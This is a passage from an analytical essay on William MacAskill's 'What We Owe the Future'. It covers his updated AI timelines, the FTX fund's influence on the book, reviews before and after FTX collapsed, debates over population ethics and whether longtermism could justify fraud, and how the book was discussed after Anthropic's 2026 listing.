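MacAskill has since moved much closer to his critics on timing. He joined Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and told 80,000 Hours that he now works on "AGI preparedness", which means taking seriously the prospect of human-level AI within about five years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider what would happen if AI produced a century of progress in a decade. They list AI takeover and value lock-in among the challenges, along with destructive technologies and the concentration of power.

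He has changed his mind less about what is at stake. In essays published in August 2025 he supposed, for illustration, that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving and that a surviving civilisation would achieve 10 percent of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value is then 8 percent of the best. Removing all risk to survival would raise it to 10 percent, while making the future as good as possible would raise it to 80 percent, a gain 36 times as large. He used the same reasoning in the 2022 endnote, with different numbers. His estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI has not changed dramatically either, and he has since given a range of 1 to 10 percent.

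In October 2026, Forethought published *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*, in which MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss spending charitable money on AI labour during an intelligence explosion. They also discuss why wealthy donors should consider letting other people decide where much of their giving goes. Bankman-Fried had done something similar in 2022 by leaving grant decisions to the fund's staff and regrantors.

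AI progress as of December 2026 is strong evidence that the timelines MacAskill held when he wrote the book were too long. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, does a growing share of their research and has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It can't yet do every human job cheaply, which was roughly the fund's test for AGI, and nobody can fully score a forecast for 2100 in 2026. But MacAskill's one-in-three chance of transformative AI this century looks much too low, and stagnation no longer looks like the most probable path. Beckstead's 20 percent chance of AGI by 2043 also looks low, and Lifland's timelines have held up better than either. Lifland's 35 percent chance of AI takeover is harder to judge, because fast progress leaves less time for safety work but doesn't settle how hard alignment is.

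### Who influenced whom

The dates make it unlikely that the fund shaped the book's main priorities. MacAskill's endnotes cite messages from historians and other experts who were checking his claims between September and November 2021, before he began advising the fund. He kept editing into 2022, but by then he was settling details.

It is easier to believe that the book influenced the fund, since MacAskill had a say in how the fund divided its money. But the fund could have chosen much the same priorities without the book. In *The Precipice*, Ord had already made the case for working on AI and engineered pandemics, and the fund's staff gave readers of that book as an example of the technology founders they hoped to attract.

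All three of MacAskill's original colleagues at the fund contributed to the book, its launch or the thinking behind it. He credits Beckstead with coining "trajectory change" in 2013, the term he uses for a lasting improvement or decline in the value of civilisation. On launch day he thanked Aschenbrenner for working on the book and Ramakrishnan for help with writing around its release.

MacAskill's interest in AI also grew after Bankman-Fried's money was gone, so the money isn't needed to explain it. The fund's interest in economic growth and moral values is a better clue to his influence, because fewer longtermist funders shared it, but those two areas received only about $10 million in total. Early drafts of the fund's list of areas, with the staff's comments, might show who proposed these two.

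## Reviews and public reputation before and after FTX collapsed

Most newspaper and magazine reviews of *What We Owe the Future* appeared in August and September 2022, when Bankman-Fried still had a reputation as a generous billionaire. The fraud was not yet public, so any doubts the reviewers had did not come from it.

### Praise and criticism in 2022

Oliver Burkeman, in the Guardian, called the book "thrilling" and liked its promise that people could feel less guilty about groceries and do more real good for humanity. Shelf Awareness, a newsletter for the book trade, found parts of it "as clear as an epiphany". Prospect's *The philosophical necessity of long-term thinking*, published on 6 October 2022, opened with a thought experiment about living every human life in turn, starting 300,000 years ago in Africa. Richard Chappell, a philosopher sympathetic to effective altruism, compared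 the book to *Animal Liberation*, a comparison MacAskill had hoped for.

Other writers criticized the book from the start. Regina Rini reviewed it critically in the Times Literary Supplement, and Barton Swaim's review in the Wall Street Journal was headlined "A Technocrat's Dream". In the Washington Post, Christine Emba saw in longtermism the hubris of people in technology and finance who think they can predict and shape the future. Brian Kateman objected in Forbes that a bigger human future could be terrible for animals. Torres attacked the book in Salon four days after publication.

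The marketing annoyed even friendly readers. Scott Alexander (2022), in his *Book Review* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, joked that if the point of a book is publicity, MacAskill is "the greatest English writer since Shakespeare". He had pre-ordered a copy months earlier at the request of effective altruism's leaders, then forgotten about it. Kelsey Piper, who had defended the movement in Vox that August, wrote in the magazine Asterisk that advertisements for the book "were everywhere", and called MacAskill's views eccentric even among effective altruists. Reich and Manuali, in *the long long long run*, asked whether he had compromised the logic of his argument to make it palatable. These complaints about salesmanship don't depend on who paid for it.

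### Population ethics

The most technical objection concerns people who may never exist. Many people think that having a happy child is neither good nor bad in itself, as long as it makes nobody else worse off. MacAskill disagrees, and Alexander explains the reasoning with the example of a child whose life would contain so much pain that creating it would be wrong. If the child's condition were made gradually milder, at some point having the child would be exactly neutral. A healthy child would have a better life than this one, so having the healthy child must be good.

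The weak point is "exactly neutral". You could hold that a range of lives is neither better nor worse than no life, without being equal to it in value. A healthy child can then be better off than a sick one even though having neither child would be no worse. But this view leaves some outcomes unranked, which is awkward for anyone comparing possible futures.

If extra happy lives add value, a second argument leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Alexander starts with 5 billion people at happiness level 100, where 0 is neutral. Adding another 5 billion at level 80 harms nobody. Moving everyone to 95 is fairer and raises the average from 90. Repeating these two steps often enough produces a trillion people at level 0.01, with lives barely worth living, although every step looked like an improvement.

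MacAskill finds this conclusion counterintuitive but doesn't think it is enough to reject the theory. He was one of 29 philosophers who signed a public statement to that effect. Alexander would rather stay in the first world and refuse the first step, even though he can't say what is wrong with it.

Kieran Setiya, a philosopher who reviewed the book for Boston Review, has a more basic disagreement about where morality comes from. City Journal quotes him as saying that morality "rests on our common humanity", which AI cannot share. Long Now Boston, a group that promotes long-term thinking, quotes another view, that "size doesn't matter in itself" and we should care about the human story continuing.

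These objections weaken MacAskill's case for preventing extinction more than his case against value lock-in. A permanent tyranny would make future lives worse than they could have been, and most people who think extra lives add nothing would still call that bad.

### Small probabilities and present needs

MacAskill calculates that 80 trillion people will live in the future if the population stays at its current size and humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species. A one-in-a-million chance of saving them all is therefore worth 80 million lives in expectation. Critics compare this to Pascal's wager, in which the prize is so large that the bet is worth taking however unlikely a win is.

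Alexander replies on MacAskill's behalf that the odds are much higher. He suggests a 1 percent chance of affecting the far future, compared with 0.000001 percent in a true Pascalian bet. That seems right about the total danger, since MacAskill put the risk of AI takeover alone at 3 percent, but it is less convincing about a single reader's donation, which may barely change that risk. A foundation with billions to spend has a stronger case, so longtermists had a particular reason to want donors like Bankman-Fried.

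Other reviewers thought the book encouraged readers to neglect people alive now. DesPardes, a site that reposted part of Setiya's review, read the book as putting the survival of the species ahead of relieving suffering and saving lives in the near term, and called MacAskill's arguments "shaky". The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* says MacAskill wants growth and technological progress "even at great cost".

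MacAskill's stated position is milder. Grace Clover's review in the Intergenerational Justice Review quotes him as "just claiming that future people matter significantly". Alexander thought this was good public relations but too meek, because someone who calls it insensitive to worry about future people has already assumed that present people come first, which is the point in dispute.

Alexander also doubted that the conflict arises often. He noted that the average biosecurity project funded by the Future Fund aimed to prevent pandemics in the next 10 to 30 years, and such a pandemic could kill people alive today. He was left unsure which everyday decisions longtermism would change. MacAskill's "significantly" doesn't help much, because a donor can't use it to decide how to divide a budget between malaria nets and pandemic prevention.

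### MacAskill's statement and the dates of the fraud

MacAskill responded publicly on 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. In *A personal statement on FTX*, MacAskill (2022) wrote that FTX's leaders had more likely than not used customer deposits to bail out Alameda. If so, he wrote, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He said that effective altruists should strongly oppose the idea that the ends justify the means.

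He posted passages from *What We Owe the Future* and *The Precipice* to show that this was not a new position. He also linked to the Centre for Effective Altruism's guiding principles and an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, on the dangers of trying to maximise anything. He had published the book's warnings three months before the collapse, so he can't have written them to limit the damage. But he admitted that he used to find worries about misuse of the movement's ideas "speculative and unlikely", and that he was probably wrong. One of the first people to reply asked him to account for his own role and any checks he had made on FTX before joining the fund. It is unclear whether he added anything about FTX to the 2023 paperback.

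Evidence from Bankman-Fried's trial in October 2023 rules out the book as the origin of the fraud. Wang testified that in the summer of 2019, three years before publication, Bankman-Fried had him and Singh change FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw more than it had deposited. Ellison testified that in June 2022, two months before publication, Alameda used billions of dollars of FTX customers' money to repay lenders who had called in their loans. The dates don't rule out an influence from longtermist ideas, however, because longtermism is older than the book and Bankman-Fried had known MacAskill since 2012.

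### Whether longtermism could justify fraud

The argument that worries critics goes like this:

1. The future could contain an enormous amount of value.
2. Money, spent well, can make it more likely that humanity achieves that value.
3. An act is right if it has the best expected consequences.
4. A certain fraud would raise a great deal of money, at a cost to customers that is tiny compared with the future.
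5. So the fraud is right.

FTX customers were missing about $8 billion. If spending that sum lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million, it would save 80 million future lives in expectation. Hardly anyone would consider the customers' losses as bad as the loss of 80 million lives.

Longtermism provides the first two steps. Krister Bykvist, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, calls longtermism's founding claims "innocent-looking". He had earlier written a book on moral uncertainty with MacAskill and Ord. The third step comes from consequentialism, which a longtermist can reject. MacAskill rejects it as a guide to action, writing in the book that we should respect constraints against harming others even on the rare occasions when breaking them would have better results.

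MacAskill's second answer, aimed at the fourth step, is that simple calculations in favour of doing harm are almost always wrong in practice, because they leave out the chance of discovery, the loss of trust and other consequences the person calculating would rather ignore. At FTX, for example, the fraud ruined the fund it might have paid for, and the fund's grantees lost money they had been promised. His third answer is that nobody should be certain that only consequences matter, so we should give weight to moral views that forbid theft and deception whatever the results.

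Someone confident enough in their own reasoning can get around all three answers. Many people who accept moral constraints think the constraints give way when the stakes are high enough, and for a longtermist the stakes are always astronomical. The distinction between naive and sophisticated calculation doesn't help, because people who make naive calculations think their calculations are sophisticated. Moral uncertainty helps only if you don't weight each theory by how much is at stake under it. If you do, a theory on which 80 trillion lives are at stake outweighs the others even if it is unlikely to be true.

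Bankman-Fried seems to have reasoned this way. Ellison testified that he called himself a utilitarian and didn't think rules against lying and stealing fit into that framework. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51 percent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 percent chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried was broadly willing to keep playing. Playing ten rounds would raise the expected value by 22 percent but leave only about one chance in a thousand that anything survived.

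Ellison was a cooperating witness, and Bankman-Fried told Piper days after the collapse that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. Philosophy may have had little to do with the fraud if that was true, but if Ellison's account is more accurate, Bankman-Fried had already rejected the constraints that MacAskill defends in the book.

Critics also argue that MacAskill had weakened such constraints himself. In Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), Torres and the magazine's editor, Nathan Robinson, discuss his early defence of earning to give. MacAskill had argued that an altruist could take a job at a harmful company, since somebody else would otherwise do the same work and give less away. Robinson recalls that MacAskill ruled out working as a concentration camp guard because he thought some acts were so immoral that nobody should do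 them. Torres thinks this distinction has no good basis.

The complaint has some force, because MacAskill never gave a precise test for which harms are acceptable. But his argument depends on the harm happening anyway, and that doesn't apply to FTX. If Bankman-Fried had left the deposits alone, nobody else was going to steal them. So the book doesn't justify fraud, and anyone who used it that way would have to ignore several of its pages. The subtler danger is that people who already think rules don't apply to them can cite the very large number of future people to justify breaking those rules.

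### Criticism after the collapse

In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 22 November, eleven days after the bankruptcy, Torres accused MacAskill of thanking climate experts he had never consulted. The book's team had expected a critical piece from Torres long before then, so FTX's collapse had less to do with the timing than it seems.

The Bulletin had asked the team about the accusation before publication, and MacAskill had denied that it was true of four of the five experts. The Bulletin published the claim with an editor's note that included his response, then tweeted the claim without the note. It later declined to correct the article on the grounds that the note provided balance. Torres claimed to have contacted all the climate scientists MacAskill thanked, but one of them, Peter Watson, said Torres had not written to him.

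The team said it had asked 106 experts for feedback and offered to show evidence about the disputed four. If that evidence is good, Torres found one mistaken acknowledgement, which the team promised to fix. The note was a poor substitute for a correction, since the Bulletin either believed the team or had reason not to. A reader's comment below Torres's article raised a more serious problem with the book. MacAskill had written that farming would survive even 15 degrees of warming, because temperatures in most regions would stay below lethal limits for crops. The reader replied that temperatures of 30 to 34°C during flowering can destroy nearly the whole harvest. That is more than ten degrees below the lethal limit, so a crop such as maize can survive and still produce almost no food.

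In December, four months after his long profile of MacAskill, Gideon Lewis-Kraus wrote about effective altruism again in the New Yorker, this time focusing on complicity. He quoted private messages from that summer in which people in the movement discussed Bankman-Fried's bad reputation in some circles and how it might harm them.

Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, published "The Deaths of Effective Altruism" in Wired on 27 March 2024, the day before a judge sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. Wired invited readers to put Bankman-Fried's philosophy on trial too. Yet much of the essay is about the harm aid can do to poor people, which has little to do with crypto or the far future.

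Academic critics also used FTX to introduce older arguments. *What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal Logos, begins with the collapse and MacAskill's messages to Musk but is mostly about history. MacAskill credits moral campaigners with abolishing slavery and dismisses the historian Eric Williams, who stressed economic causes. The essay criticizes him for citing Robin Blackburn as an ally against Williams, although Blackburn considers his findings consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis. It also says he tells the story of the Quaker abolitionist Benjamin Lay without mentioning Lay's hostility to the values of the marketplace.

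Alexander had raised a milder doubt about the same chapter in 2022. He accepted that campaigners ended slavery sooner, but wasn't sure that slavery would still exist without them. MacAskill needs something close to this second claim, because he uses abolition as his example of a moral change that lasts.

Newspapers review books when they come out, while scholars take longer. Plant (2023), *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, appeared a year after the book. Later pieces would therefore have been more academic even if FTX had survived. They would probably also have been more critical, because people with no strong opinion about a year-old book don't usually write about it. So the difference between Burkeman and Wenar is not enough to show that opinion turned against the book.

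Writers who covered the subject more than once are better evidence of how the collapse affected opinion. Torres was hostile before and after. Crary criticised the movement in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021), more than a year before the book came out, and was still a critic when she described its launch coverage as "largely positive" (Crary 2023). Lewis-Kraus's focus shifted more clearly, from MacAskill's character and ideas to what people around Bankman-Fried knew. FTX seems to have changed the questions journalists asked more than the objections philosophers made.

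### The book's standing in 2026

The argument resumed when Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public on 19 November 2026, creating a new fortune. The New York Times report quoted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* called it the largest stock market listing ever, raising more than $80 billion. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and several have ties to effective altruism.

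Torres had anticipated Anthropic's listing in September. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) argues that effective altruism "produced" Bankman-Fried and is about to receive billions more. Torres treats the book as evidence of hypocrisy, contrasting MacAskill's talk on *The Daily Show* of giving away half his income with a launch party at a vegan restaurant where dinner cost $438 a head. Torres also now presents the $10 million promotional budget as money MacAskill had been given, though the figure originally came from one source's account of a suggested ceiling.

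Two other critics attacked the movement in the week of the listing. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, thinks Bankman-Fried showed how the movement helps some wealthy people rationalise their hubris and selfishness. Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism’s big payday*, worries that utilitarians can easily convince themselves that self-serving acts are for the general good, especially when money is supposed to bring about that good. Her argument is similar to the one about confident reasoners, but it uses mansions and private jets as examples rather than fraud, and does not depend on claims about the far future.

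MacAskill was more cheerful, telling the Sunday Times on 29 November that the listing was "a huge unlock of charitable money" that would arrive in stages over the next year. The philosopher Eric Schliesser, blogging as nescio13, replied the same day in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (2026). He says he has only ever opposed MacAskill's longtermism and is happy for effective altruist friends who can "show their faces in polite society anew" after FTX.

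It bothered him that the interviewer never asked whether effective altruists had helped to build the technology that might kill everyone. He compared next year's donations to winning a hand of whist on the Titanic. Moskovitz, whose foundation paid for student copies of the book, has similar worries, even though he was one of Anthropic's earliest investors. He has said publicly that AI is advancing too quickly for society to control. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is losing other allies in the AI safety movement.
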